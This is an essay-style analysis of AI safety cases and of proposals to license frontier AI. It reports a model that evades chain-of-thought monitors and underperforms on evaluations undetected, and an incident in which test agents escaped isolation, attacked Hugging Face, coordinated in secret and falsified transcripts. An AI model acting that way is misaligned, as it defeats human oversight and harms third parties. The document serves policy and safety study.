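Monitoring could compensate for unreliable tests by catching misbehaviour when it happens. The most useful record to monitor is the chain of thought, the reasoning that a model writes before it answers or acts. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026), published with GPT-6 Astra on 3 September, reports that Astra's chain of thought is harder to monitor than GPT-5.6 Sol's. Astra has more control over what it writes there and is less likely to include incriminating information. When OpenAI pushed Astra to evade the monitors, the model could deliberately underperform in evaluations without detection and sometimes got past the monitors while carrying out sabotage tasks.

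According to Forkast, Astra scored 60.9% on a measure of control over its own reasoning, compared with 16.1% for Sol. Forkast also reports that a monitor that read only the reasoning caught less than 11% of misbehaviour when the model had instructions to evade it. Gizmodo quotes OpenAI as finding, in one evaluation, that telling Astra about a monitor could make it shorten its reasoning disproportionately. The Stack reports that Tomek Korbak, a member of OpenAI's technical staff, wrote that this kind of monitoring "has no good substitute now".

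OpenAI released the model anyway and gave reasons. Most of the worrying results came from tests that instructed Astra to evade monitoring, which users do not normally do. OpenAI found no sign that Astra hides messages in innocent-looking text, and in its other tests Astra broke security and safety restrictions less often than Sol. In a simulation of more than 54,000 internal coding tasks, Astra received about half as many flags for the more serious kinds of misbehaviour.

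These reasons are less independent than they look. If the flags depend partly on what a model writes in its reasoning, a model that writes less could receive fewer flags without behaving better. Astra may well be better behaved, as OpenAI's other tests also suggest, but a safety case could not count the flags as separate evidence until someone had checked whether writing less reduces them.

In a safety case that depends on monitoring, results for one model are poor evidence about its successor, even if the developer has not changed the monitor. Suppose a developer expects 100 sabotage attempts a year and has shown that its monitor catches 99% of them, so that one succeeds. If the next model hides its intentions and the monitor catches only 11%, 89 succeed.

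### The Hugging Face attack as a test

In July 2026 OpenAI was using ExploitGym to measure how well several models could hack. It gave them fewer safeguards than its public products have, to see their full ability, and relied on keeping the agents isolated. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) describes how the agents escaped, attacked Hugging Face and later gained control of part of OpenAI's own research systems. A model that OpenAI never intended to release carried out most of the attack. METR counted about 1,200 agents that had made contact with one another, of which about 700 joined the attack.

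A safety case for this evaluation would have needed at least the claims below.

| Claim | What happened |
|---|---|
| The agents cannot reach the internet | They reached it, as an agent in an earlier training run had done on 26 May |
| Agents with separate tasks cannot communicate | They sent one another more than 70,000 messages and files |
| Tests of the isolation show that it will hold | OpenAI had tested it, but the agents found flaws that nobody knew about |
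| An agent that cannot complete its task will stop | Many continued; 93% of the tasks they discussed were among the 198 that no OpenAI model had ever solved |
| Monitors will detect misbehaviour in time | OpenAI was not running its chain-of-thought monitors on this evaluation, and the alert that exposed the attack came eight days after it began |
| Staff will take warnings to people who can stop the work | A team had seen unauthorised messages and internet access in late May, but the leaders who handled a related incident on 5 July did not know about the agents' message board |
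| Transcripts are an accurate record of what agents did | Agents had falsified small parts of about 7% of the transcripts that METR examined |

Some of these claims would have been easy to check in advance. A reviewer who asked for evidence of monitoring would have learned that the monitors were off. The claim about isolation was harder to check, because nobody could have listed flaws that were still unknown. But a reviewer could have objected that OpenAI was asking models to find unknown flaws while relying on its own defences to have none. Such an evaluation is also circular, because it is meant to measure how well the models can break into systems, but the developer has to know roughly how well before it can trust the isolation. A developer could deal with this by starting with a few agents and adding more only after checking what the first ones did.

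After the warnings in May, OpenAI should have re-examined the claim that the isolation worked. Its agents had disproved that claim by reaching the internet about six weeks before the attack on Hugging Face. On 5 July, the security team repaired a system after heavy agent activity had caused an outage, and OpenAI then resumed the evaluations without understanding what the agents had been doing. Work on the Nimrod's safety case similarly continued after a duct ruptured on another aircraft. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that the company missed or failed to act on several signs. According to CyberScoop, OpenAI concluded that the attack was a failure of alignment as much as of security.

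OpenAI says that its current monitors would have alerted its security team more than a day before the break-in. But it had improved its detection during the investigation using what it knew about the attack, so the result probably overstates how early it would detect a new kind of attack. OpenAI also found that the instructions and software used in ChatGPT can make attempts to compromise infrastructure over 100 times rarer. But those instructions would also change the result of an evaluation meant to measure a model's full ability, so developers need to protect evaluations in ways that do not alter the agents' performance, such as monitoring and stronger isolation.

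The evidence about the attack has limits as well. METR's three investigators spent six days at OpenAI and examined about 1,300 transcripts. Because there was so much material, they left much of the analysis to AI agents, which they call "often-unreliable". Their data lacked a small part of the activity, and OpenAI could remove confidential details from their report. The investigators did not check OpenAI's account of the warnings in May, so that account depends on the company's word, although a company has little reason to invent its own failures.

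Some agents refused to take part, and one wrote that hacking the company was clearly unethical. A developer couldn't base a safety case on such refusals, because others raised the same objection but joined in after another agent told them to go ahead.

### Assurance 2.0 and putting numbers on confidence

Assurance 2.0 requires deductive steps, which keep doubt from compounding through the reasoning but don't remove doubt about the evidence. If an argument rests on ten independent pieces of evidence, each 95% certain, the chance that all ten are right is still about 60%, however good the logic that connects them.

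Under the method, a claim is unsupported as long as a defeater is unanswered. This rule would have been more useful in May 2026, when it would have required OpenAI to treat one agent's access to the internet as a challenge to every evaluation that used the same isolation. The rule works only if the person who sees the problem knows which safety cases it affects.

*Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases* (2025) applied Assurance 2.0 to an argument that a model lacks dangerous hacking skills and tried to estimate how confident a developer should be in that argument. It found numerical estimates difficult to produce, but trying to produce them helped improve the argument. It also proposed using language models in place of experts in the Delphi method, where participants make separate estimates, read one another's reasons and revise their estimates.

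That makes the process cheap and easy to repeat, but it doesn't guarantee that the estimates are accurate. Models with similar training may make the same mistake, so agreement among ten of them may be little better evidence than one model's estimate. The estimates are probably more useful for finding the weakest part of an argument than for deciding whether its total risk is below a limit. If a developer is 99% confident in nine claims and 70% confident in the tenth, it should investigate the tenth first, even if all the figures are rough.

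### Safety cases that reopen

Fixed review dates suit AI models badly because users can discover new abilities in a model within days. Lee and colleagues draw on proposals for dynamic safety cases, which connect claims to measurements that continue while the system is in use. The developer chooses an indicator for each important claim and sets a limit in advance. If the indicator crosses the limit, the claim loses its support and the developer has to reconsider the decisions that depended on it.

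For the claim that agents with separate tasks cannot communicate, the indicator might be the number of messages that one agent leaves where another can read them, with a limit of zero. OpenAI's agents left the first such message on 12 May, about two months before the attack. OpenAI later found that unauthorised communication had become more common during a training run that contributed to the model behind most of the attack. Tracking the indicator during that run could have given the company a reason to stop before the model reached ExploitGym.

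But OpenAI found that trend by looking back, after it knew what to look for. A dynamic safety case can respond only to things that somebody chose to measure. Developers could partly deal with this by including general signs of trouble, such as unexplained network traffic or unexplained outages like the one on 4 July, and treating them as defeaters until someone finds the cause.

False alarms are the main drawback of monitoring. If a company runs a million sessions a day and its monitor wrongly flags one in 10,000, staff must examine 100 false alarms every day and may learn to dismiss them. A higher threshold for flagging would produce fewer alarms, but the monitor would miss more real problems.

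Someone must also have the authority to stop work while the case is open. OpenAI now expects staff who receive its most severe alerts to pause the activity unless they can show within 30 minutes that the alert is false. Staff must therefore justify continuing, as a licensee must at a hold point in nuclear licensing. The rule would be stronger if an outsider could confirm that staff followed it, especially when a pause was expensive.

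### What AI authors have left out

Feakins and colleagues, who work in the older tradition of safety engineering, argue that frontier AI researchers have adopted the term "safety case" but much less of the method. They mainly object that most of these cases defend releasing a finished model, chiefly on the grounds that its developer has tested it and found no serious problem. They contrast this with an aircraft, which is safe because of decisions engineers made throughout its development, not merely because test flights ended without a crash.

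Under the proposal, a safety case would begin before training and continue until the developer retires the system. It would cover decisions such as which data to leave out and whether a new design will make a model's reasoning harder to read. Developers would also keep a hazard log, a running record of each hazard and the response to it. Once they had reduced a risk as far as they could, a named risk owner would either accept what remained or pay for further work.

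Feakins and colleagues give the example of a model that could help someone make a weapon of mass destruction. Its knowledge comes partly from its training data, which are too vast for a developer to remove everything relevant. The developer can train the model to refuse dangerous requests and, because refusal training is imperfect, then train it to reason about safety rules. The risk owner has to judge the remaining risk and any side effects, such as a greater tendency to flatter users. The example shows the order of the decisions well, but it doesn't measure how much each step reduces the risk. Feakins and colleagues accept that many of safety engineering's quantitative methods may not work for frontier AI.

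They also find faults in individual arguments. In the cyber inability template, for instance, they point to a claim that an AI system poses no risk of a new kind of cyberattack. The template gives evidence for this claim but no argument for why that evidence is enough. They also object to dividing a model's development into separate safety cases, such as one for the first stage of training, because decisions at one stage affect the hazards at the next.

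The Hugging Face attack strongly supports the main complaint made by Feakins and colleagues. The model responsible for most of the attack was for internal research, so a developer that wrote safety cases only before public release would never have written one for it. The relevant evidence came from training. Feakins and colleagues also read Hilton and colleagues, who work on AI safety cases, as implying that arguments about a company's culture matter only for less capable systems. They reply that a safe organisation may matter more as systems become more capable. The attack supports this reply too, because the failure to pass on a warning at OpenAI was as important as any property of the model.

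A hazard log alone would not have been enough, however. The Nimrod's log listed the fire risk, but nobody dealt with it. A company also has to give someone the time and authority to act on it.

### Whether good cases will arrive in time

Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, one of METR's three investigators, doubts that AI companies will produce strong enough safety cases before they build very dangerous systems. He would count a case as strong enough if it showed that the company's total risk of causing an existential catastrophe was very low, perhaps below 0.25%. He puts companies' chance of success below 20% if AI that outperforms the best human experts arrives within four years.

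One of his reasons is that a company would have to protect its models from theft by the most capable states. He thinks it is very unlikely to manage this in that time without crippling its work. Developers would also have to rule out scheming. Even if nearly all the evidence turned out well, he thinks he might still see a 3% chance of scheming, and the company would need other evidence to reduce that risk about twelvefold. These probabilities are one researcher's guesses. But the limits on testing support his general point, because no feasible number of tests can show that a model would not take a rare opportunity it has never had.

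Greenblatt also expects companies to continue without a strong case, since a long pause would let their rivals overtake them. He doesn't think a more careful company should necessarily stop alone, because it could use its models to reduce the danger from others. OpenAI did pause some training after the Hugging Face attack, at what it calls significant cost, so companies will sometimes stop. But Greenblatt is considering pauses of many years, and a pause of a few weeks is weak evidence of whether a company would accept one that long.

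His other objection is that arguing for a model's safety may bias researchers, as Leveson warned it could bias engineers. According to Feakins and colleagues, he would prefer developers to concentrate on collecting evidence. They reply that a proper safety case involves doing this, because developers gather evidence about risk throughout development. Following that practice would address much of his concern about bias, but it would not produce the missing evidence any sooner.

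Supporters of safety cases can reply that a weak argument is still useful if it is explicit. Feakins and colleagues say that building the argument should help developers find gaps in their work. In OpenAI's case, the author of even a one-page argument for the ExploitGym run would have had to state who was monitoring the agents, and would have had no good evidence for it. The author could have found that gap without a solution to scheming or protection against every state.

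This reply is a reason to write the argument but not to rely on its conclusion. A developer may fill the gap with a hopeful assumption, and managers may later cite the document as proof of safety, as happened with the Nimrod. To prevent that, the author could state which claims lack support and what the company will not do until it has the evidence. Greenblatt's alternative, a report of the known risks, could expose the same gaps if its writers had to answer the same questions, including whether the monitors had been turned on.

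## Licensing advanced AI on the strength of a safety case

The European Union, the United States and Britain have no general law that requires developers to get permission before training or releasing a frontier AI model. Their existing laws mostly require developers to assess their own models, disclose the results and report serious incidents. Several proposals from 2026 would let a government stop a model. An older plan from ControlAI, a campaign group, would license developers and bar some systems that lack a safety case.

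### Reports, audits and permission

EU law comes closest to requiring a safety case. Under the AI Act, a developer must notify the European Commission of any general-purpose model that takes more than 10²⁵ floating-point operations (FLOP), or single arithmetic steps, to train. The developer must then assess and reduce the model's systemic risks, such as help with mass-casualty attacks, and can show compliance by following a voluntary code of practice published in July 2025. Companies that sign the code give the Commission's AI Office a model report, normally by the time they release the model. In it, they must justify accepting the remaining risks, describe the safety margins, and state what conditions would make the justification fail.

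A conscientious developer could therefore submit a report that amounts to a safety case, but it can start selling the model without the AI Office accepting the report. Since 2 August 2026 the Commission has been able to demand documents, run its own evaluations, and fine a company up to 3% of its worldwide turnover or €15m, whichever is higher. It can also require a company to restrict or withdraw a model. The Commission has to find a problem before it can use that power, and people will probably already be using the model by then.

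California's SB 53 has applied since January 2026. Its main duties apply to companies with revenue above $500m that train models with more than 10²⁶ FLOP. They must publish a framework for managing catastrophic risks, publish a report with each new model, and tell the state about critical safety incidents, usually within 15 days. When Anthropic endorsed the bill, it pointed out that many leading companies already worked this way. The law added penalties for companies that break their own commitments. The maximum is $1m per violation, which is less than half an hour of revenue for a company that takes in $20bn a year.

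New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, imposes similar duties and gives companies 72 hours to report an incident. Illinois's SB 315 adds independent audits.

Suppose a developer's argument for releasing a model has a serious gap. If the law requires only that the argument be published, the model goes on sale and readers can criticize the gap. If the law requires an audit, an outsider may find the gap, but the model stays off the market only if the law blocks release after a bad result. An auditor who checks only whether the company followed its own framework may not look for the gap. If the law requires permission, the model stays off the market until the developer has repaired the argument.

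Companies can also satisfy a publication law without revealing the reasoning they actually use. In *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, Mowshowitz says Anthropic wrote one framework to comply with SB 53 and kept its Responsible Scaling Policy alongside it. He takes this as proof that a company will prepare one document for the law and another "for real". A licence would not prevent this, but it could make the document written for the law binding, as an accepted offshore safety case is.

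Britain has less law on the subject than California. The Joint Committee on Human Rights' *Wide-ranging AI Bill needed to address severe human rights risks* says that British regulators cannot test AI systems before release or block the release of one that poses an unacceptable risk. The AI Security Institute tests models only when developers agree.

### What the proposals would change

The House of Commons Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee published *Guardrails for Growth* in November 2026. According to SCL, a British society for technology lawyers, the committee wants a new regulator, separate from the AI Security Institute, and a bill in the next parliamentary session. In the United States, Anthropic circulated a draft bill in October. Politico obtained the draft, and CNA's *Anthropic quietly pitches its own AI safety Bill to US lawmakers* describes it. Anthropic's chief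 executive published a different set of principles on 30 November in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026). On the same day, OpenAI proposed capability thresholds in *People must remain in control of the future*. ControlAI's *A New Regulator for Advanced AI Systems* predates all of these plans by more than a year.

| Proposal | Who decides | At which stage | On what evidence | Power to refuse |
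|---|---|---|---|---|
| Commons committee | A new regulator; ministers set the acceptable risk | Training, testing, release, and after material changes | Safety assessments that outsiders scrutinise | Pause training, delay or prohibit release, suspend a service |
| Anthropic's draft bill | A federal judge, if the Commerce Department asks | Release or use | Developers' tests and independent evaluations | Suspension, only for an imminent risk above fixed thresholds |
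| Amodei's principles | A public authority | Start of training, internal use, release | Risk assessments, tests and audits | Block training, internal use or release |
| OpenAI's thresholds | Not specified | Before a model passes each threshold | A demonstration that safeguards are sufficient | Not specified |
| ControlAI's plan | The AI Security Institute, as a statutory regulator | Before training, and before building on a licensed model | Plans for reducing risk; a "robust safety case" for some systems | Refuse a licence or order a shutdown |

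Only ControlAI's plan uses the term "safety case", but the Commons committee asks for something similar. Developers of high-risk systems would have to substantiate their safety claims and repeat the assessment after a material change in a system's abilities, safeguards or use. It is less clear that the committee wants a licence. If a regulator has only a veto, a developer may release a model unless the regulator prohibits it, whereas a licence requires the developer to wait for approval. Understaffing would therefore let unreviewed models be released under a veto but delay them under a licence.

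Anthropic's draft sets a much higher threshold for intervention. The government could block a model only if it posed a foreseeable and imminent risk of causing more than $1bn in damage, or of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people. The cause would have to be a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model escaping its developer's control. The independent evaluators would register with the Commerce Department and could take payment from the companies they assess, provided the payment did not depend on the result. They would have 72 hours to report an imminent risk. Business Today's *Anthropic quietly pitches draft bill to limit how Washington halts dangerous AI* reports that even then the department would have to ask a judge in the District of Columbia to stop the model.

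The word "imminent" matters as much as the figures. Suppose evaluators believe there is a 1% chance that a model will help someone kill 10,000 people within a year. That probability is 1,000 times the limit Britain's nuclear regulator, ONR, uses for accidents that kill 100 or more, yet a judge might reasonably decide the danger was not imminent. Mother Jones' *Anthropic's AI safety bill has an alarming threshold for government action* (2026) also objects that the list of causes leaves out harms such as AI-powered fraud.

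The company says the draft represents its *Advanced AI Framework*, which Anthropic (2026) published in June. That document is less restrictive in some respects. It covers a fourth risk, AI that automates research and so speeds up the other three, and it recommends overriding state law only in narrow areas and only if the federal law is at least as strong as its own strongest measures. It also calls for a risk report, which is close to a safety case, at least every six months. An outsider should be able to follow most of the reasoning in the public version and reach a similar conclusion about the risk.

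One option in the framework would stop the government agency from acting on its own view of that risk. The agency could intervene only in certain cases, such as when a report was missing, the evaluator was unqualified, or the developer or evaluator found that the danger was significant. If government scientists found a danger that both had missed, the agency would first have to show that the evaluator was not good enough. At ONR, by contrast, inspectors use their own judgement to decide whether a plant may start.

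Stanciuc (2026), in *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash*, reports that Anthropic promised to revise its October draft bill after safety advocates said it would make a dangerous model harder to stop. Charlie Bullock of the Institute for Law & AI, a think tank, called the draft "pretty reasonable" but weaker than the FRONTIER Act, a bill in the House of Representatives. The House bill would let the government halt the deployment of dangerous models, according to The News International's *What Anthropic's draft AI bill would let Washington block?*

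Amodei's November principles are considerably stronger than his company's October draft. According to Mynavi News' *Anthropic、次期AIモデルの事前学習を6週間以上延期 CEOが規制の5原則を提唱* (2026), a company would assess the risk when it starts to train a new frontier model, when it starts to use one internally, and before general release. The authorities could block any of these steps. A company would also have to wait about 60 to 90 days before using a much more capable model to improve its successor, so that people had time to study it. States could pass stricter laws in most areas. Amodei still rejects a pause, arguing that authoritarian states must not build advanced AI first, that AI will bring great benefits, and that companies can build it safely.

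OpenAI's proposal names nobody who would judge whether a developer's safeguards were sufficient. Its thresholds would rest partly on perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts text:

perplexity = exp(−(1/N) × Σ ln pᵢ)

N is the number of tokens in the text, and pᵢ is the probability that the model gave to the token that came next. If the model gives every correct token a probability of 1 in 4, its perplexity is 4. Better models have lower perplexity. The score also depends on how a company divides text into tokens. A perplexity of 4 with half-word tokens is equivalent to 16 with whole-word tokens.

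InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026) reports that OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, accepts that the scores are hard to compare between companies and do not capture gains from step-by-step reasoning. OpenAI calculated its published figures on its own code, so outsiders can't check them. A regulator could make the scores comparable by choosing one secret set of texts and scoring every model per character, but it would still need other tests for reasoning. OpenAI suggests that the first threshold should depend on whether people can monitor the model. This is sensible because GPT-6 Astra is much harder to monitor than its predecessor.

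ControlAI would require a licence to train a model with more than 10²⁵ FLOP, another to run a data centre capable of more than 10¹⁷ FLOP per second, and a third to build applications on a licensed model. Applications that add no significant capability would get automatic approval. The data-centre threshold is low. About 100 of Nvidia's H100 chips, which went on sale in 2022, would be enough to exceed it at their rated speed, and a centre at the threshold would need more than three years at full speed to train a model with 10²⁵ FLOP. The plan also bans some systems regardless of any safety case, including any that surpass human intelligence in general tasks.

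The group has since put more weight on bans. Mondaq's *Will The UK Change Its Course On AI Regulation?* (2026) describes a bill, drafted by ControlAI and introduced by the MP Alex Sobel in September, that would prohibit artificial superintelligence and monitor the resources that could contribute to it. Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar have proposed an American equivalent. A ban is a coherent alternative to licensing, because if no developer could make a valid safety case for superintelligence, an application process would only encourage developers to submit invalid ones.

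### An argument in five premises

The argument for licensing frontier AI by safety case needs five premises:

1. The possible harm is grave enough for the state to require permission in advance.
2. Detailed rules would go out of date too quickly to do the job.
3. The developer should have to prove that its model is safe enough.
4. A regulator could tell a good safety case from a bad one.
5. The state could enforce a refusal.

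Someone can accept that AI is dangerous and still oppose licensing it on the strength of a safety case. They might think safety cases are unnecessary because officials could write good detailed rules, or that a licence would give false reassurance because no regulator could judge the safety case behind it.

### Is frontier AI like nuclear power?

People who want AI to be licensed in advance often compare it with nuclear power. In *How AI Can Be Regulated Like Nuclear Energy* (2023), the safety engineer Heidy Khlaaf argues that anyone who makes this comparison should accept what nuclear regulation involves, including licences and safety cases. Her *Toward Comprehensive Risk Assessments and Assurance of AI-Based Systems* (2023) identifies the main obstacle, which is that engineers assess a system's safety for a defined set of operating conditions, and no such set is defined for a general-purpose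 model.

The two technologies do share relevant features. Few companies can afford either, an accident could harm people who never agreed to the risk, and the operator knows far more about the system than the state does. Advanced chips also give governments something physical to control, as uranium does.

But a reactor stays where it was built and contains a known amount of radioactive material, whereas a thief can copy an AI model in hours and nobody knows the most harm the model could do. Nuclear engineers can also calculate what happens when a pump fails. Nuclear licensing is a good guide to dividing responsibility between company and state, but these differences make it much less helpful in deciding what evidence to demand. Khlaaf's point about operating conditions also suggests that a licence should cover specified uses of a model, such as a service for vetted customers, rather than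 the model in general.

Amodei prefers to compare AI with cars, aircraft and drugs, and proposed in a June essay that regulation be modelled on the Federal Aviation Administration, which certifies aircraft in the United States. Computer Weekly's *Lack of resources greatest hurdle for regulating AI, MPs told* (2026) reports that Baroness Chakrabarti made a similar comparison with medicines at a parliamentary hearing. These industries need approval before sale, so the case for prior permission does not depend on AI being as dangerous as a nuclear reactor. The comparison with medicines is limited, however, because a frontier developer can't run a trial with real terrorists, whereas a drug company can test a medicine on people who have the disease it is meant to treat.

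Sceptics can answer that the predicted disasters have not happened. AI agents had broken into companies' systems by October 2026, but Business Today notes that no such incident had caused mass casualties or billions of dollars in damage. It might then be enough to let companies release what they like and make them pay for any harm that results.

Liability works poorly when the harm exceeds what the company is worth. If an attack causes £20bn of damage and the developer is worth £10bn, it can pay for at most half, so even a rational company would spend too little on prevention. A court also has to trace the harm to the developer, and compensation can't bring back people who were killed. Amodei wants to keep liability alongside regulation, and Mowshowitz agrees. The argument that liability is not enough seems sound for models that could plausibly help to kill thousands of people or escape control,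 but not for a model that can only write bad code or give poor financial advice.

### Rules that would soon be out of date

In *Leashes, Not Guardrails* (2025), Coglianese and Crum argue that AI is too varied and changes too fast for fixed barriers. They favour management-based regulation, in which the law requires a company to analyse its own risks, write a plan to manage them and follow that plan, while officials monitor it. They compare this to a dog's leash, which allows the dog to explore but protects other people only if someone holds the other end. A licence based on a safety case is a strict form of the same idea, because the company must also persuade the regulator before it starts.

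Compute thresholds show how quickly a precise rule can become outdated. If better methods cut the computation needed for a given ability by two-thirds each year, a model that takes 10²⁵ FLOP to train today will take about a tenth of that in two years. A dangerous model could then fall below the threshold in ControlAI's plan. Anthropic uses the same figure in its framework and acknowledges there that a threshold based on capabilities may eventually be better.

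Not every rule would go out of date like this, though. OpenAI was not running its reasoning monitors on the evaluation that led to the Hugging Face attack, and a rule that developers must monitor agents during hacking tests would have been easy to write and check. A flexible regime might even have been worse than such a rule, because a company could have argued that isolation made monitoring unnecessary.

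*From Principles to Rules* (Schuett, Anderljung and colleagues, 2024) recommends that governments start by requiring developers to follow high-level principles, have regulators closely oversee how developers apply them, and urgently build up the regulators' capacity. As knowledge improves, the regime should probably rely more on specific rules. The limits of current knowledge are therefore a better justification for non-prescriptive licensing than the claim that rules can't work. A regulator could require monitoring, secure records and incident reports now, and use safety cases where nobody yet knows the right precaution, such as how to establish that a model isn't hiding its abilities.

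### Who has to prove what

Anthropic's October draft would require the government to show a judge that a model is dangerous, whereas a licence would require the developer to show that it is safe enough. This difference matters only when the model's safety is in doubt.

The evidence may leave the safety of many frontier AI models in doubt. In an invented example, companies apply to release 100 models over some years. The evidence clearly indicates that 60 are safe and one is dangerous, but leaves the other 39 in doubt. Four of the 39 are in fact dangerous. If the government has the burden of proof, all 39 are released, including those four. If the developers have it, all 39 wait, including 35 that would have done no harm. Which rule is better depends on how much harm the four would do and how much people would lose while the 35 are delayed. A single attack that killed thousands would outweigh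 a lot of delay, but people could also die because of the delay if one of the 35 would have sped up a cancer treatment.

Some critics object that developers can't make such a case, because nobody can prove that a model will never behave in a particular way. Nuclear operators don't have to prove that an accident will never happen either, since the law accepts some remaining risk. The objection is stronger for the most capable models, because developers don't yet know how to rule out scheming to a high standard. If the regulator insisted on very strong evidence, the licensing requirement would effectively ban those models until the science improved.

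ControlAI would accept that result. A government that wouldn't should say openly that it will license some models on weak evidence, and should limit their use accordingly, for instance by keeping them away from laboratories and power networks. This approach leaves developers with a reason to improve their evidence.

### Whether a regulator could judge the case

Mary-Ann Stephenson of the Equality and Human Rights Commission told the parliamentary hearing covered by Computer Weekly that resources were the greatest hurdle in regulating AI. Her commission's budget has stayed at £17.1m since 2012, which she said was equivalent to a 35% cut. The witnesses preferred better coordination among existing regulators to a single AI regulator. At least 13 existing regulators have duties relating to AI. The witnesses were mostly discussing discrimination and other harms in particular settings, which specialist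 regulators may well be the right ones to judge, but those regulators are unlikely to know whether a model could break out of a test environment.

Only a handful of companies build frontier models, so a licensing body would have fewer cases to review than the Equality and Human Rights Commission has employers to monitor. It could charge the companies, as ONR charges nuclear operators. If 200 staff cost £200,000 each, including overheads, the body would need £40m a year. Five companies with revenue of £10bn or more could split this for at most 0.08% of revenue each. Funding is therefore more a political obstacle than an economic one. Recruitment is harder, because AI companies want to hire the people who can judge these safety cases.

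This creates a danger of regulatory capture, in which a regulator comes to serve the industry it oversees. Inspectors who hope to work for a developer may hesitate to refuse its application, and those who have just left one may share its assumptions. A regulator may also depend on companies for its understanding of the technology. Capture can begin before the regulator exists. The News International points out that Anthropic would be subject to the law it drafted. The draft may still be sound, and Anthropic had published the underlying policy months before, but legislators should be especially careful with clauses that limit what the state can do.

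Private evaluators have the same problem, but worse. If a developer picks and pays its evaluator, it can choose the one likely to demand the least. Anthropic's draft bans payment tied to the result, but a strict evaluator can still lose the next contract. Anthropic's framework discusses this danger and suggests better protections. The government could rate evaluators on the rigour of their public reasoning and assign the best ones to developers at random, at least when the stakes are high. The industry could pay for evaluations through a common fund, and evaluators could face a waiting period before taking a job with a developer. All of these would help, but none appears in the press accounts of the draft bill.

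Mowshowitz doubts that risk reports would be hard to game. He also says testing by companies and third parties is already normal, so a duty to test changes little unless a bad result has consequences. Licensing would create those consequences, but it would also give companies more reason to hide bad results. The regulator would need the right to run its own tests, read internal messages about the model and speak to staff in private. People who report problems would also need protection, which the Commons committee and Anthropic's framework both recommend.

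This is probably the weakest of the five premises. A new regulator could check today whether monitors are on, whether the tests were adequate and whether a claim follows from its evidence, and those checks would have exposed most of the failures before the Hugging Face attack. Neither it nor anyone else could yet confidently judge a claim that a very capable model has no hidden aims. When the regulator can't judge a claim, the burden of proof requires it to refuse, but ministers and investors would press it hard to consent.

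### Making a refusal stick

In June 2026 the American government showed that it could stop access to an AI model. The News International reports that export controls forced Anthropic to halt access to two of its models on 12 June, and that the company restored access on 1 July, the day after the government lifted the restrictions. CNA describes the two models as Anthropic's most advanced. Frontier developers need huge data centres, paying customers and bank accounts, all of which a government can restrict. An official order is less effective against secret training or a company's internal use of a model, so a regulator would also need access to records of how companies use their computers.

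Open-weight models are harder to license because nobody can recall published weights, and a licence can't impose conditions on users the regulator doesn't know about. Publishing the weights would therefore have to be a separate hold point. Usually only an inability argument could justify publication, because users can remove the safeguards. The strongest open-weight models would fail if they had dangerous capabilities, while most smaller ones would pass easily or need no licence.

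Lehane warns against turning frontier safety rules into "open-weights policy by another name". He says most open models compete on cost and control instead of leading in capability, and that they help people defend computer systems. This is a good reason to set the threshold by capability, but it does not justify exempting an open model that can do the same damage as a closed one.

Foreign rivals limit what one country's licensing can achieve. A British regulator could prevent a company from selling a model in Britain but not from training it in California, and an attacker abroad could still use that model against a British hospital. An American licence would cover more of the leading companies, but not Chinese ones. If it delayed American developers by two years, the most capable models might come from a country with no licence. A two-month delay would not cost them the lead if they were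 more than two months ahead. Foreign competition is therefore a strong objection to very slow licensing but a much weaker one to hold points that take weeks.

International agreement would weaken it further. The Commons committee wants ministers to set out, within three months, Britain's AI goals for its G20 presidency in 2027, but says that talks must not delay safeguards at home. The prime minister, Andy Burnham, has proposed a "Manchester Compact" for the G20 summit that November, according to IBTimes UK's *Andy Burnham Calls for Global AI Safeguards as Risks Near 'Tipping Point'* (2026). His four safeguards include human control, transparency about risks and assessment by independent experts, but not a licence.

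Politics may be the most immediate obstacle. Stanton (2026), in *Anthropic CEO names 5 principles for AI rules as Democrats eye oversight*, expects more interest in legislation after Democrats take control of both houses of Congress in January 2027, but a cool reception from the White House, where President Trump has dismissed calls for regulation.

### Whether a licence would protect the largest companies

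Any licensing requirement keeps some companies out of the market. Economists call this entrenchment when it protects established companies from new competitors, even if no official is corrupt. A safety case costs about the same to write whatever a company earns. A £20m safety case would be 0.1% of annual revenue for a developer earning £20bn and 20% for one earning £100m. Large companies can also afford to wait for a licensing decision, while a small one may run out of money.

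Anthropic's framework deals with this by exempting smaller companies. It covers a developer only if its models take more than 10²⁵ FLOP to train and it either earns more than $500m a year from AI or spends more than $1bn a year on AI research and development. That protects start-ups, but it would also exempt a company that earned $400m and spent $900m on research, even if its model were as dangerous as any on the market. Revenue is a reasonable basis for setting fees but a poor one for deciding who needs a licence, because a model's ability to help an attacker doesn't depend on what its developer earns or spends.

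A better way to help small companies is to lower the cost of a good safety case. The regulator could publish accepted arguments for common situations and advise companies before they apply. A company that built on another developer's licensed model could rely on that developer's safety case for everything it had not changed. ControlAI's automatic approval for minor applications follows similar reasoning. Some entrenchment would remain, because the first companies through the process would learn what the regulator accepts. Governments would have to weigh that against the current situation, in which there are no public rules and a few large developers already set the safety standards for everyone else.

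### One model, from training to a later update

This invented example combines the hold points of a nuclear licence with powers from the Commons committee's report and Amodei's principles. A company applies in January to train a new model. The model doesn't exist yet and can't be tested, so in its first safety case the company argues only that the training run will be safe enough. It forecasts the model's abilities from those of earlier models, sets scores at which training must stop, and presents evidence about isolation, monitoring and protection against theft. Inspectors visit the data centre, find that the monitors do not cover one group of machines, and withhold consent until the company connects them.

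In March the half-trained model scores far above the forecast in hacking tests. The claim that it could not break out of its isolation relied on that forecast, so the claim is no longer supported and the company has to stop training. The company offers to turn off the model's access to outside networks entirely. The regulator agrees after its own testers spend two weeks trying to break out of the isolation. Without a hold point in the middle of training, the company would have had to decide alone whether to accept the two-week delay.

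Training ends in June, and the company wants its staff to use the model. This also needs the regulator's consent, because the model could sabotage research or attack the company's systems from inside. The regulator allows staff to use the model for security and safety work but makes the company wait 90 days before using it to improve its successor. Meanwhile, evaluators assigned by the regulator try to disprove the main claims in the safety case. They find that the model recognises many of the company's tests, so the company withdraws its claim that the model is trustworthy and relies on restrictions and monitoring instead.

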